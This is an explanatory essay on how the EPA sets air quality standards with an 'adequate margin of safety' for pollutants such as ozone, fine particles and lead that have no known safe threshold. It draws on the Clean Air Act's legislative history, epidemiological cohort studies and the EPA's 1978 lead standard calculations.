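# Setting a margin of safety for pollutants with no known safe threshold

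## What the Clean Air Act asks for, and what a missing threshold takes away

The Clean Air Act is the main federal law on air pollution in the United States. Under section 109, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets National Ambient Air Quality Standards ("air standards"), which are nationwide limits on the concentration of a pollutant in outdoor air. EPA has set them for six pollutants: ozone, particulate matter, sulfur dioxide, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and lead. Each state must limit emissions from factories, power plants and other sources so that its air meets the standards. Ground-level ozone is a gas that forms when sunlight acts on exhaust fumes and solvent vapours. Fine particles (PM2.5) are no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs.

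Congress told EPA to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". A margin has to be measured from some starting level. For ozone and fine particles, researchers have found harm down to the lowest levels they have studied, so EPA has no known safe level to measure from. It must still pick a number and defend it in court. People who want to limit catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence may face a similar difficulty if they also have no known safe level to start from.

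### The words of section 109(b)(1)

Primary air standards protect public health, and secondary standards protect public welfare, which includes crops, visibility and buildings. Under section 109(b)(1), a primary standard must be "requisite to protect the public health", "in the judgment of the Administrator", and must leave an adequate margin of safety. The Administrator is the head of EPA and must base that judgment on air quality criteria, which are EPA's published account of the science. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to air standards, quoted this provision in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026).

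According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act* (2001), the Supreme Court accepted the government's reading of "requisite" as "sufficient, but not more than necessary". An Administrator can therefore break the law by setting a standard that is either too strict or too lax.

"Public health" covers more than the health of the average person. *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*, Thompson's critical history from 1979, quotes the Senate committee behind the 1970 law. The committee wanted the standards to protect "particularly sensitive citizens", and it named people with asthma and emphysema who are exposed to outdoor air in their daily lives. It asked EPA to judge their needs by a representative sample of the sensitive group.

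Congress borrowed the term "margin of safety" from engineering. Thompson found the phrase in a 1969 mine safety law, which required hoist cables strong enough to hold a fully loaded platform with a proper margin to spare. A mining engineer knows the load and can test how much the quality of the rope varies. The Senate committee wanted its margin to cover "hazards which research has not yet identified", and nobody can test how large those are. For pollutants it classed as hazardous, Congress asked for an "ample" margin instead of an "adequate" one, but didn't say how large either should be.

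The phrase "in the judgment of the Administrator" gives the choice to a political appointee. Scientists advise the Administrator and courts review the decision, but the D.C. Circuit reads the phrase as an express grant of authority, which judges must respect as long as the Administrator stays within the limits of that grant.

### How EPA makes a standard

The Administrator first lists a pollutant and then publishes air quality criteria for it. The criteria must "accurately reflect the latest scientific knowledge" about the pollutant's effects, and EPA meets that duty with a long review of the research called an Integrated Science Assessment. The Administrator must propose a standard at the same time as issuing the criteria. After the public comments on the proposal, EPA issues a final rule, which has the force of law.

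Nearly all of the work today is revising old standards. In 1977 Congress ordered the Administrator to complete "a thorough review" of the criteria and the standards every five years. The Administrator largely decides the rest of the procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). EPA (2024) divides a review into planning, assessment and decision. During planning, the agency gathers views from scientists and the public, sometimes at a workshop, and writes a plan with a schedule and a list of the scientific questions that matter for policy. During assessment, its staff write the science assessment and estimate how much of the pollutant people breathe and what harm follows. A policy assessment then connects the science to the choices open to the Administrator.

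An independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), reads this work and recommends revisions. Congress scheduled the panel's advice to arrive about a year before the Administrator's deadline. The Administrator may reject the advice but must explain why if the rule differs from it in any important respect.

EPA has not always reviewed its standards on time. It did not review its 1987 particle standards until it lost a lawsuit over the delay in 1994. The Administrator can also act early. In the Kentucky case, the D.C. Circuit held that he can revise a standard between the five-year reviews without first completing a thorough review. The case concerned EPA's decision to lower the annual PM2.5 standard from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. EPA announced its reconsideration in June 2021, published new science and policy assessments in May 2022, proposed the change in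 2023 and issued the final rule in March 2024. The court upheld the rule in June 2026.

Challenges to an air standard go directly to the D.C. Circuit, without first going through a trial court. The judges decide for themselves whether EPA had the legal authority to act. On the merits, they apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, checking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation. They defer heavily to the agency's reading of scientific data.

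### What the number leaves out

The 9 micrograms in the PM2.5 standard is only its level. Monitoring also requires an indicator, the substance measured to represent a wider mixture. Until 1987 the indicator for particles was total suspended particles. EPA then switched to PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, and later added PM2.5 because finer particles seemed to behave as a different pollutant.

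The averaging time is the period over which a monitor's readings are averaged, and limits with different averaging times can't be compared by their numbers alone. From 1979 EPA limited ozone to 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, and in 1997 it switched to an eight-hour average. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency explained that an eight-hour limit of 0.09 would have given roughly the same protection as the old limit. Ozone peaks and then falls, so a longer average is lower for the same air.

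The form is the statistic that EPA compares with the level. For example, a hypothetical monitor might record yearly averages of 8.0, 8.6 and 10.1 where the level is 9. The area passes if the form is the three-year average, which is 8.9, but fails if the form is the worst single year. An Administrator can therefore make a standard more cautious by changing the form or the averaging time without changing the level, so anyone debating whether a standard is strict enough has to consider all four of its parts.

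### With a threshold and without one

A threshold is an exposure below which a pollutant causes no harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollutant is harmless below 50 units and makes people ill above that. EPA divides 50 by a safety factor of 5 and sets the standard at 10. The 50 is the anchor, a fact or rule that determines where a standard should be set. The 40 units between the anchor and the standard are the margin of safety, the extra protection beyond what the established evidence requires. If the scientists were wrong and harm begins at 30, a standard of 10 still protects everyone.

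A threshold does not settle how large the factor should be. John Middleton, the federal air pollution commissioner who first proposed the margin to Congress, told senators in 1970 that some people wanted standards ten times lower than the smallest observed effect and that "others have different views". In 1974 a panel of the National Academies suggested going at least 50 percent below the concentrations at which people had fallen ill. The first rule gives a standard of 5 for the invented threshold, and the second gives 25. Thompson took this difference as a sign that the whole concept was arbitrary. That conclusion seems too quick for a pollutant with a real threshold, because nobody expects harm at 5 or at 25, and the two camps disagree only about how much room to leave for error.

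Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second pollutant has no threshold and that each unit causes 2 deaths per million people. A standard of 10 units allows 20 deaths per million, a standard of 5 allows 10, and a standard of 1 allows 2. The arithmetic doesn't determine which standard to choose. A safety factor doesn't help, because the Administrator must first choose a level to divide, and nothing in the curve justifies choosing one level over another. An Administrator who starts from 10 units and divides by 5 gets a standard of 2 units, which allows 4 deaths per million. One who starts from 5 gets a standard of 1 unit, which allows 2.

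The word "requisite" also gives less guidance without a threshold. The first pollutant has a level at which health is safe, so any cut beyond that level and a reasonable margin is more than necessary. For the second, cutting from 10 units to 9 saves two lives per million, and so does cutting from 2 to 1. Protection is incomplete at any level above zero, so an Administrator cannot determine from the text alone where above zero to stop.

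### Two meanings of "no threshold"

Lawyers call ozone and particulate matter nonthreshold pollutants, as the Supreme Court did in 2001. Adler (2000), in *American Trucking and the Revival (?) of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, defines such a pollutant as one for which the best available science indicates that some harm occurs, "or might occur", at any level above zero. The word "might" covers both pollutants that have no threshold, so that every exposure does some damage, and pollutants that may have an undiscovered threshold below the levels anyone has studied.

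Evidence seldom distinguishes between the two. Thompson describes an ozone experiment, much cited at the time, in which four healthy men breathed the gas for one hour at each of four concentrations. At the lowest, 0.1 parts per million, two of them showed a slight rise in airway resistance. One showed a rise at each of the two middle concentrations, and all four did at 1.0. Finding no effect at 0.1 in so small a group could not have shown that this level was safe for children, pregnant women or the elderly. Nor can the effect seen there show that effects continue at every lower concentration.

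The difference matters because a margin of safety still makes sense if a threshold exists, since the margin can allow for uncertainty about where it lies. EPA's air office tried to work this way in the 1970s. It defined the "threshold risk" of a possible standard as the chance that pollution would exceed the threshold of the most sensitive group when the air just met that standard, and it asked health experts to estimate that chance. For ozone at 0.12 parts per million, one expert put the probability of harm through lowered resistance to bacterial infection below 0.5 percent, a second put it above 50 percent, and a third above 80 percent. Thompson pointed out that even if the experts had agreed, the Administrator would have had no guidance on what probability was acceptable. If no threshold exists, the method fails because the threshold risk is 100 percent at every level, and the only question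 left is how much harm to allow.

An EPA Administrator who must certify that a standard protects health will find it easier to speak of an uncertain threshold than of an accepted number of deaths. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Institute for Justice and the Cato Institute* (Mellor, Bolick and colleagues, 2000) quotes a former EPA attorney who complained that the agency had described evidence of harm at all concentrations as uncertainty about where the threshold lay. The brief came from two libertarian groups that wanted the Supreme Court to strike down section 109(b)(1) for pollutants with no known threshold, so its account of EPA's motives deserves some caution.

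### What Congress knew in 1970 and in 1977

Mellor and colleagues argued that Congress in 1970 believed every pollutant it was regulating had a threshold. They could point to Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the bill through the Senate and promised Americans "air that will have no adverse effects on their health". They added that scientists had by then named safe levels above zero for the pollutants EPA was likely to regulate.

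Thompson found only one page of general discussion of the margin of safety in a 1,596-page legislative history. At the hearings, Muskie asked Middleton whether EPA could set a standard at a level with no effects. Middleton answered that identifying such a level was "very likely not possible". He proposed that EPA take the lowest level at which researchers had observed an effect and set the standard below it, with a margin. This method doesn't require a true threshold, but its starting point is weak because more sensitive studies can find effects at lower levels. Congress probably assumed that EPA could find a protective level by some such method, but it is much less clear whether its members believed that biological thresholds exist.

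The House committee responsible for the 1977 amendments wrote, in passages that Mellor and colleagues quote, that the primary standards rested on the assumption that a provable no-effects threshold exists, and that this "appears to be false". It cited a National Academy of Sciences study which found that damage to health rose and fell with concentration, "with no sharp lower limit". The committee called the safe threshold at best "a necessary myth to permit the setting of some standards". It also considered setting standards at zero or at natural background levels, but rejected this as a philosophy that "ignores all economic and social consequences and is impractical".

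Muskie told the Senate much the same. In the debate of June 8 (Congressional Record, 1977), Senator Garn of Utah said the existing standards were sufficient to protect people's health. Muskie replied that "there is no threshold health effect" and that absolute protection would require zero emissions, which he called impossible in areas with dirty air.

Congress then left the wording of section 109(b)(1) unchanged. Mellor and colleagues called this an abdication, because the members knew that the old instruction no longer fitted the science and declined to write a new one. The 1977 amendments also allow a more generous reading. They created the five-yearly review, and legislators who expect a judgment to need regular revision may reasonably leave its content to the official who makes it. On either reading, the only reason the House committee gave for stopping short of zero was practical and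 economic, and the courts have since barred EPA from considering cost when it sets a standard.

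## Finding out whether a pollutant has a safe level

A threshold can apply to one person or a whole population. A population's threshold is the exposure below which a pollutant harms nobody, so it can't be higher than the threshold of the most sensitive member. A population may have no threshold even if every person in it has one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 20 units. At 5 units, the quarter of the population with thresholds below 5 falls ill. At 1 unit, one person in twenty falls ill, and at 10 units, half do. The concentration-response curve, which relates the level of a pollutant to the amount of harm in a population, is then a straight line that starts at zero. It has no flat part, although almost everyone can tolerate some pollution.

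Now suppose that the most sensitive people can tolerate 4 units, so that thresholds are spread evenly from 4 to 20. This curve is flat up to 4 units and then rises. At 4 units, a fifth of the first population is ill and none of the second is, so the difference is easy to see. Ozone and fine particles have much smaller effects on death rates, usually a few percent or less, and researchers have to detect them among deaths from all other causes.

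### Testing for a threshold in ozone

Researchers can have volunteers breathe a measured dose of ozone in a chamber, but they can't study deaths this way, so they use public records instead. In *The Exposure–Response Curve for Ozone and Risk of Mortality*, Bell, Peng and Dominici (2006) used daily deaths, weather and ozone readings from 1987 to 2000 for 98 urban communities, home to more than 40 percent of Americans. They compared each day's deaths with the average ozone level on that day and the day before, and adjusted for temperature, humidity, season and day of the week. A city's smoking habits and poverty hardly change from one day to the next, so they can't easily distort this comparison.

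Deaths rose by 0.32 percent for each extra 10 parts per billion (ppb) of ozone. The 95 percent interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) ran from 0.17 to 0.46 percent. On days that met the federal standard of the time, deaths rose by 0.30 percent for each extra 10 ppb (0.15 to 0.45).

These estimates assume a straight line, so Bell and colleagues also tried methods that could reveal a threshold. They discarded all days above a chosen ozone level and looked for an effect in the rest. The effect remained with a cutoff of 15 ppb, but it was smaller and not statistically significant with cutoffs of 10 ppb or lower. They also fitted models with no effect below a set level, trying levels from 5 to 60 ppb in steps of 5. At best, these models fitted marginally better than the straight line. Finally, they fitted a spline, a flexible curve, which was almost flat from 0 to about 10 ppb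 and roughly straight above that.

A flat stretch below 10 ppb could indicate a threshold, but it could also result from too little data. Limiting the data to days below 20 ppb removed 73 percent of the days, and limiting it to days below 5 ppb left 73 of the 98 communities with too few days to analyse. A threshold this low would also have little practical use, because a standard set there might be impossible to meet. Bell and colleagues put background ozone, the amount present without local pollution, at 10 to 25 ppb.

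Studies elsewhere agree more on the size of the effect than on the shape of the curve. *Short term association between ozone and mortality* covers 45 million deaths in 406 cities in 20 countries. It estimates a 0.18 percent rise in deaths (0.12 to 0.24) per 10 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 0.35 percent per 10 ppb, which is close to the American figure. But *Non-Linear Concentration-Response Relationships between Ambient Ozone and Daily Mortality* covers 13 Japanese and Korean cities, and in seven of them a J- or U-shaped curve fitted better than a straight line, which suggests a threshold. *Ambient air pollution and cause-specific risk of hospital admission in China*, which covers 252 cities, reports a possible ozone threshold near background for respiratory disease, and none for fine particles.

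The U-shaped curves may be misleading. Taken literally, they mean that deaths rise as ozone falls towards zero, but nobody thinks ozone protects people. Ozone is often low where other pollutants are high, so those pollutants may cause the extra deaths at low ozone levels. If so, they may also explain the apparent threshold.

### Following millions of people who breathe fairly clean air

Most of the evidence on low levels of fine particles comes from cohort studies, in which researchers follow a large group for years and compare death rates between people who breathe cleaner and dirtier air. The largest use the records of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. Di, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population*, followed 60.9 million enrollees from 2000 to 2012. They estimated pollution for every square kilometre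 of the continental United States from monitor, satellite and weather data, and assigned each person the annual average for their ZIP code.

Di and colleagues found that a rise of 10 micrograms per cubic metre in PM2.5 was associated with 7.3 percent more deaths (7.1 to 7.5). When they kept only the years in which PM2.5 was below 12 micrograms, the annual standard at the time, and ozone was below 50 ppb, the figure rose to 13.6 percent (13.1 to 14.1). The curve relating PM2.5 to deaths was almost straight, with no sign of a threshold down to about 5 micrograms.

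In *Evaluating the impact of long-term exposure to fine particulate matter on mortality*, Wu, Braun and colleagues (2020) extended the records to 2016, covering 68.5 million people. They analysed the data in five ways and found that cutting PM2.5 by 10 micrograms per cubic metre lowered the death rate by 6 to 7 percent. They estimated that a standard of 10 instead of 12 would have saved 143,257 elderly people's lives in a decade (115,581 to 170,645).

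The Health Effects Institute, a Boston research body funded by EPA and the motor industry, paid for three projects on low exposures. The American project used the same Medicare records. The Canadian project followed adults from three censuses. The European project combined 15 smaller cohorts, which had data on smoking and weight, with seven very large ones built from official registers. Boogaard, Crouse and colleagues (2024) reviewed all three for the institute in *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels of Ambient*. The table gives the rise in deaths for each extra 5 micrograms of PM2.5, with 95 percent intervals. The figures from Di and colleagues have been converted to that unit. All the estimates come from a Cox model, which compares the death rates of people with different exposures after allowing for age, sex, income and similar differences.

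| Study | People | Average PM2.5 (low end) | Rise in deaths, everyone | Rise in deaths, exposure below 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues, Medicare to 2012 | 60.9 million | 11 (5th percentile 6.2) | 3.6% (3.5 to 3.7) | 6.6% (6.3 to 6.8) |
| US project, Medicare to 2016 | 68.5 million | 10 (minimum 2.8) | 3.2% (2.9 to 3.6) | 16.9% (15.4 to 18.5) |
| Canadian project | 7.1 million | 8 (minimum 2.5) | 4.1% (3.6 to 4.7) | 3.1% (2.4 to 3.8) |
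| European project, smaller cohorts | 325,000 | 15 (minimum 3.2) | 13.0% (10.6 to 15.5) | 29.6% (14.0 to 47.4) |
| European project, registers | 28 million | 8 to 19 by country (5th percentile 3.9 in Norway) | 5.3% (2.1 to 8.5) | 9.5% (0.2 to 19.7) |

In every row except the Canadian one, the effect is larger among people with low exposures. If these populations had a threshold a little below 12 micrograms, it should be smaller. Epidemiologists call a curve that is steeper at low exposures supra-linear. Such a curve makes it harder for an Administrator to decide where to stop than a straight line would, because each further cut saves more lives than the one before.

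The estimates at low concentrations are much less stable than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. Di and colleagues counted every year a person spent under 12 micrograms. The later Medicare analysis counted only people who stayed under 12 throughout, and its estimate is more than twice as large. The Canadian team found no association among the roughly 70 percent of its cohort who lived below 10 micrograms, even though its curve for the whole cohort was supra-linear. Boogaard and colleagues called this inconsistency "not readily explained". The European evidence below 10 micrograms comes mainly from Norway and Stockholm.

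The three teams then repeated their work with one exposure model and matching methods, on 81 million people aged 65 and over. For each additional 5 micrograms, deaths rose by 4.2 percent in Europe (1.5 to 6.9), 3.9 percent in Canada (3.2 to 4.6) and 2.5 percent in the United States (2.1 to 2.9). The curves still differed in shape, with the Canadian and Norwegian ones steeper at low levels and the American one shallower. The combined curve showed some added risk down to about 4 micrograms, but with wide uncertainty below 7.

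Cork, Mork and Dominici (2024), in *Methods for Estimating the Exposure-Response Curve to Inform the New Safety Standards*, went back to the Medicare records and found that deaths rise sharply at low concentrations. Analysts have therefore drawn a nearly straight curve, a shallow one and a steep one from data on largely the same people. None of these curves goes flat, but they give different estimates of how many deaths a tighter standard would prevent. When the Canadian team used its own results to redraw the low end of a curve used for worldwide estimates, the estimated number of deaths from fine particles rose by 1.5 million a year.

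Results for long-term ozone exposure are less consistent. Di and colleagues found 1.1 percent more deaths per 10 ppb (1.0 to 1.2) and no threshold down to 30 ppb, but the increase was only 0.1 percent when they estimated exposure from the nearest monitor instead of their model. In the later Medicare work for the institute, the ozone curve was almost flat below 45 ppb. The European team found fewer deaths where ozone was higher, probably because those places had less of the other pollutants.

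### How a real threshold can disappear from the data

The researchers in these cohort studies estimated outdoor pollution near each participant's home instead of measuring personal exposure with monitors. People in the same ZIP code breathe different air depending on their street, their job and how well their windows seal, so the estimates contain errors that can hide a threshold that exists.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pollutant is harmless up to 8 units and that each unit above 8 causes one extra death per thousand people. A researcher assigns everyone in an area the area's average exposure, but true exposures range evenly from 4 units below the average to 4 above. In an area with an average of 6, exposures run from 2 to 10. A quarter of the residents are above 8, by 1 unit on average, which causes 0.25 extra deaths per thousand residents. The same calculation gives 1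 extra death per thousand at an average of 8, 2.25 at 10 and 4 at 12. The researcher's curve rises smoothly from zero, starting at an average of 4 units, with no sharp bend at 8. An Administrator who relied on it would wrongly believe that breathing 6 units kills people, when only people breathing more than 8 are at risk.

The statistician Louis Anthony Cox, who chaired CASAC when EPA last reviewed the particle standards in full, has argued that this happens in practice. *The association of low-level air pollution with birth weight* (2025) cites his finding that the gap between estimated and measured PM2.5 was large enough to smooth a curve into an approximately straight line. The study, which covered births in places below the World Health Organization's guideline levels, tested for a threshold near the bottom of its exposure range, and its estimates didn't change. But the test used estimated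 exposures, so it can't fully answer Cox's point.

Exposure error also tends to make the slope look shallower than it is. When Wu and colleagues corrected for it in Medicare data from the northeastern states, the association with deaths grew, though the interval widened. Exposure error can therefore cause studies to miss a safe level and underestimate the harm above it. Boogaard and colleagues add that the errors are too complicated for anyone to be sure which way they bias the results, and that no study has focused on error at low concentrations.

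The error is probably worst at low concentrations. Clean air is mostly rural, and regulators put most of their monitors in cities. ZIP codes average 24 square kilometres in Los Angeles County and 268 in Texas, so an average for a rural ZIP code covers more varied air. Fewer people also live at low concentrations. In the Dutch part of the European project, only 27,129 people lived below 12 micrograms, and the model estimated that 5 more micrograms would cut deaths among them by 83 percent, with an interval from 27 to 96 percent. A small and unusual group can produce implausible estimates like this one.

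### What EPA and the World Health Organization concluded

EPA reviewed the particle evidence in its 2019 Integrated Science Assessment and concluded that long-term exposure to PM2.5 causes cardiovascular disease and early death. It also concluded that the evidence on deaths supported a straight-line relationship between exposure and risk, with no threshold. A 2022 supplement added newer studies, and Boogaard and colleagues report that the Medicare and Canadian projects featured prominently among them. EPA kept its main conclusions but was more confident about some parts of the curve than others. The evidence for a straight line was good above about 8 micrograms, but below that level results differed on whether the curve was straight, steeper or shallower.

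EPA was more guarded about ozone. In its 2020 assessment, it concluded that short-term exposure causes respiratory harm, but it lowered its rating for deaths from "likely to be causal" to suggestive. It saw no clear threshold in the population studies, though it was less certain at low concentrations. Whether there is a threshold for deaths matters less to an Administrator once the agency no longer considers the link between ozone and deaths reasonably well established.

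In 2021, the World Health Organization halved its guideline for annual PM2.5 from 10 micrograms to 5. It relied on a review of 25 studies, which found 4 percent (3 to 5) more deaths for each additional 5 micrograms, and a somewhat larger effect in the nine studies with average exposures below 12. In the cleanest population in the review, 5 percent of people lived below 3 micrograms, so a guideline of 5 is close to the lowest exposures that researchers have been able to study. The organisation pointed to documented harm above 5, which does not establish that air below 5 is safe.

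### Do the particles cause the deaths?

People in dirtier places could be dying sooner for some reason other than pollution. Epidemiologists call such a hidden reason a confounder, and it causes the most trouble when the effect under study is small. Hess and Chan (2025), in *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort*, found that Medicare enrollees poor enough to qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, had about two and a half times the odds of dying of other enrollees. Suppose a group that researchers can't identify has two and a half times the usual death rate, and its share of the population is 2 percentage points higher in dirtier areas. Deaths in those areas would be almost 3 percent higher even if pollution had no effect. That is about the increase the Medicare studies attribute to 5 micrograms of PM2.5.

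Critics can cite several results that would be odd if fine particles caused deaths everywhere. In two regions of Canada, deaths were lower where PM2.5 was higher, and the researchers couldn't explain this by lifestyle or access to health care. In the large European registers, the association between PM2.5 and deaths disappeared once researchers adjusted for nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from traffic.

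Hess and Chan examined which people accounted for the association in the cleanest tenth of the Medicare data, where PM2.5 averaged no more than 4.68 micrograms per cubic meter. They compared 153,781 people who had died with ten times as many who had not. Each extra microgram raised the odds of death by 1.3 percent (0.5 to 2.2). But the effect appeared only among Native Americans, who made up 3.1 percent of the deaths. Their odds rose by 21 percent (11 to 32), or by 11 percent (1 to 21) among those who qualified for Medicaid. When Native Americans were excluded, the association was no longer statistically significant.

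Hess and Chan offered several explanations. Poverty, chronic illness and poor medical care may make Native Americans unusually sensitive to particles. Wood stoves and smoking, which the Medicare files don't record, may also play a part, and the exposure model performs badly in the mountain states where most of this group lived. If greater sensitivity explains the result, the lack of a threshold is real, because some of the most vulnerable people in the country live in some of its cleanest outdoor air. But smoking or exposure error may instead have hidden a threshold, and their data can't show which explanation is right.

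According to Wu and colleagues, the chair of CASAC and some other scientists wanted EPA to set aside studies that rely on ordinary regression and focus on methods designed to identify causes. In response, Wu and colleagues used both. In one method, they predicted each area's PM2.5 from its incomes, smoking rates, weather and other traits, then matched areas that had similar predictions but different actual levels. After matching, the measured traits were nearly unrelated to pollution, much as they would be in a randomised trial. The results hardly differed from those of ordinary regression.

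This answers the complaint about method, but matching can balance only measured traits. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this, and said their causal conclusion holds only if they accounted for all the important confounders. Studies of smaller groups with fuller records better address the concern about smoking. Di and colleagues used a survey of 57,154 Medicare enrollees that asked about smoking, weight and income, and found that smoking and income had no significant association with PM2.5. In a Canadian survey cohort, adjusting for lifestyle reduced the rise in deaths per 5 micrograms from 6.0 to 4.2 percent, so lifestyle accounted for only part of the increase. The European cohorts that recorded each person's smoking gave larger estimates than the registers that didn't.

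Other researchers have studied changes in pollution that are unrelated to how people live. Deryugina, Miller and colleagues (2016) used shifts in local wind direction, which bring in dirtier air without making anyone poorer or more likely to smoke. They estimated the effect of short-term PM2.5 exposure on deaths among elderly people in Medicare, and found it concentrated in about a quarter of them. *Estimating Causal Effects of Long-Term PM2.5 Exposure on Mortality in New Jersey* (Wang, Kloog and colleagues, 2016) controlled for all fixed differences between neighbourhoods, so that lasting poverty in an area could not be mistaken for an effect of its air. Studies like these are harder to dismiss than another large regression. They support the claim that fine particles kill, which is also where the critics' case is weakest, but they don't settle the shape of the curve relating exposure to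 deaths at 4 or 5 micrograms per cubic metre.

Better statistics can't fully close that gap. Cork and colleagues tested seven ways of estimating a curve on simulated data, including some with a built-in threshold at 5. They warned against ordinary regression where pollution affects some people more than others, and recommended flexible causal methods for very large samples. Even those methods need comparable people at every level of exposure, but almost no one in the United States breathes air with only 1 or 2 micrograms of PM2.5. The US Medicare team left the lowest 1 percent of exposures out of its curve because estimates at the edge of the data were unstable.

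## Choosing whom to protect, which effects count, and how to add caution

Even with a perfect exposure-response curve for ozone or fine particles, the EPA Administrator would still have to make three decisions before setting a standard. The first is which effects are harmful enough to prevent, since they range from a slight shift in blood chemistry to death. The second is whose health to protect, since some people tolerate much less pollution than others. The third is where in the calculation to add the margin of safety. EPA's work on lead shows these decisions most clearly because the agency published its arithmetic step by step.

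### When a change in the body counts as harm

The Senate committee behind the 1970 law wanted air that would have no "adverse" effects on sensitive people, but didn't define "adverse". For effects on the lungs, EPA borrowed a definition from the American Thoracic Society, a professional body of lung specialists. Under the society's 1985 guidelines, a change is adverse if it is medically significant, for example because it interferes with normal activity, causes a bout of illness or permanently injures the lungs.

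Deaths and hospital admissions are easy to classify. It is harder to classify the effect on a healthy volunteer who breathes ozone in a chamber and for a few hours can't blow out as much air as before. In its revised guidelines of 2000, the society advised that a small, temporary loss like this is not necessarily adverse by itself, but is adverse if the person also has symptoms such as coughing or chest pain. It also recognised harm to a population. If pollution slightly lowers everybody's lung function, perhaps nobody falls ill that day, but more people have little lung function to spare when they next get an infection.

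EPA used the 1985 guidelines when it revised the ozone and particle standards in 1997. Judge David Tatel, dissenting in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), wrote that EPA had followed them to identify which effects were "significant enough" to warrant protection, and he offered this as evidence of a disciplined process. But the guidelines only sort effects by kind and don't specify how many people may suffer an adverse effect, or how often. EPA described the most certain effects of ozone below 0.08 parts per million as adverse but "transient and reversible", and it did not try to eliminate them.

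For lead, EPA had to make more of the judgment itself. Its *National Primary and Secondary Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (1978) listed the lowest blood lead level at which researchers had found each effect in young children.

| Lead in blood (micrograms per decilitre) | Effect in young children |
|---|---|
| 10 | Lead inhibits an enzyme that helps to make haem, the part of haemoglobin that carries oxygen |
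| 15 to 20 | Protoporphyrin, an ingredient of haem, starts to build up in red blood cells |
| 40 | Anaemia |
| 50 to 60 | Learning deficits and nerve damage |
| 80 to 100 | Symptoms of severe brain disease |

Nobody doubted that anaemia is harmful, but commenters on the proposed standard disagreed about whether a build-up of protoporphyrin is an adverse effect. Protoporphyrin builds up when lead blocks the last step in making haem, and a laboratory can measure this long before a child feels ill. Ten commenters denied that the build-up was an adverse effect, arguing that protoporphyrin isn't toxic to cells, that the child still makes enough haem, and that a shortage of iron can cause the same build-up. Five others replied that lead was disrupting a basic function of the cell, and that this was an impairment with or without symptoms.

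EPA took a position between the two. It saw no significant risk at 15 to 20 micrograms, where the build-up first appears, but judged that by 30 the effect had progressed far enough to be adverse. It therefore made 30 the maximum safe level for an individual child. This was somewhat below the threshold for anaemia and further below the threshold for nervous system damage. It was also the level above which the federal Center for Disease Control considered a child unduly exposed. Only the last reason supports 30 in particular, since the others would have supported 25 or 35 nearly as well.

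### Protecting a group but not everyone in it

EPA chose children aged 1 to 5 as the sensitive group. Lead affects them at lower blood levels than it affects adults, and they swallow more of it because they put their hands and other objects in their mouths. No one commenting on the proposal disagreed, but several pointed out that some young children face greater risks because of inherited conditions, poor diets or homes in city centres. EPA accepted this but had no data to estimate a separate threshold for them. It also suspected that lead might be especially dangerous during pregnancy, but had too little evidence to say so.

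EPA chose to keep 99.5 percent of all young children below 30 micrograms. It could not have chosen 100 percent, because blood lead varies widely among children who breathe the same air. The distribution has a long upper tail, so a few children will be above 30 even when the average is low. EPA estimated that if the air in central cities just met the standard, 20,605 children there would still be above 30 micrograms, and it acknowledged that an air standard could not protect everyone.

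This fits the Senate committee's instruction to judge a sensitive group by a representative sample. The instruction matters most for a pollutant with no safe threshold, because a standard that protected the most sensitive person would have to be zero. An Administrator who sets the standard for the group instead can choose a level above zero, but has to decide what share of the group to leave unprotected.

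Even a small sensitive group can determine the standard for the whole country. The D.C. Circuit held in 1998 that if a pollutant harms the health of sensitive people, EPA "must strengthen the entire national standard". Hess and Chan found an association between fine particles and deaths among Native Americans. If the particles explain that association, rather than smoking or faulty exposure estimates, the same rule would apply to Native Americans.

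### From blood lead to air lead

EPA regulates the air, so it had to turn a limit on lead in children's blood into a limit on lead in the air. It started with how much blood lead varies among children with similar exposures. In studies, this spread was a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. A factor of 1.3 means that about two-thirds of children fall between the average (here, the geometric mean) divided by 1.3 and the average multiplied by 1.3. Using 1.3, EPA calculated that the average had to be 15 micrograms per decilitre to keep 99.5 percent of children below 30.

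Much of the lead in children's blood came from food, water, paint and other sources that an air standard can't control. EPA attributed 12 of the 15 micrograms to these sources, which left 3 for lead from the air. In places with little lead in the air, children's blood averaged 12.7 micrograms. Studies that traced lead by its isotopes suggested that about two-thirds came from sources other than air, or 10 of the 15 micrograms.

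Finally, EPA needed to know how much blood lead rises as air lead rises. Its scientific review estimated a rise of 1 to 2 micrograms per decilitre of blood for each microgram per cubic metre of air, with children at the upper end of the range or slightly above it. A study of children near a smelter in Idaho found a rise of 1.95. EPA divided the 3 micrograms by a ratio of 2 and set the standard at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over a calendar quarter.

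Most of the lead producers and users who commented thought this far too strict, and 20 of them proposed 5 micrograms instead. They complained that EPA had created an excessive margin by making a cautious assumption at every step. The Food and Drug Administration endorsed the target of 15 but considered the margin for young children disturbingly narrow.

The arithmetic supports the Food and Drug Administration. New York City's records showed a spread of 1.4 to 1.5 among its children. With a spread of 1.4, the average would have to be about 12.6 to keep 99.5 percent of children below 30. EPA attributed 12 micrograms to other sources, which leaves 0.6 for the air and gives a standard of 0.3. With a spread of 1.5, the average would have to be about 10.6, so even removing all lead from the air would not have met the target. EPA kept 1.3 because it thought measurement errors accounted for part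 of the observed spread.

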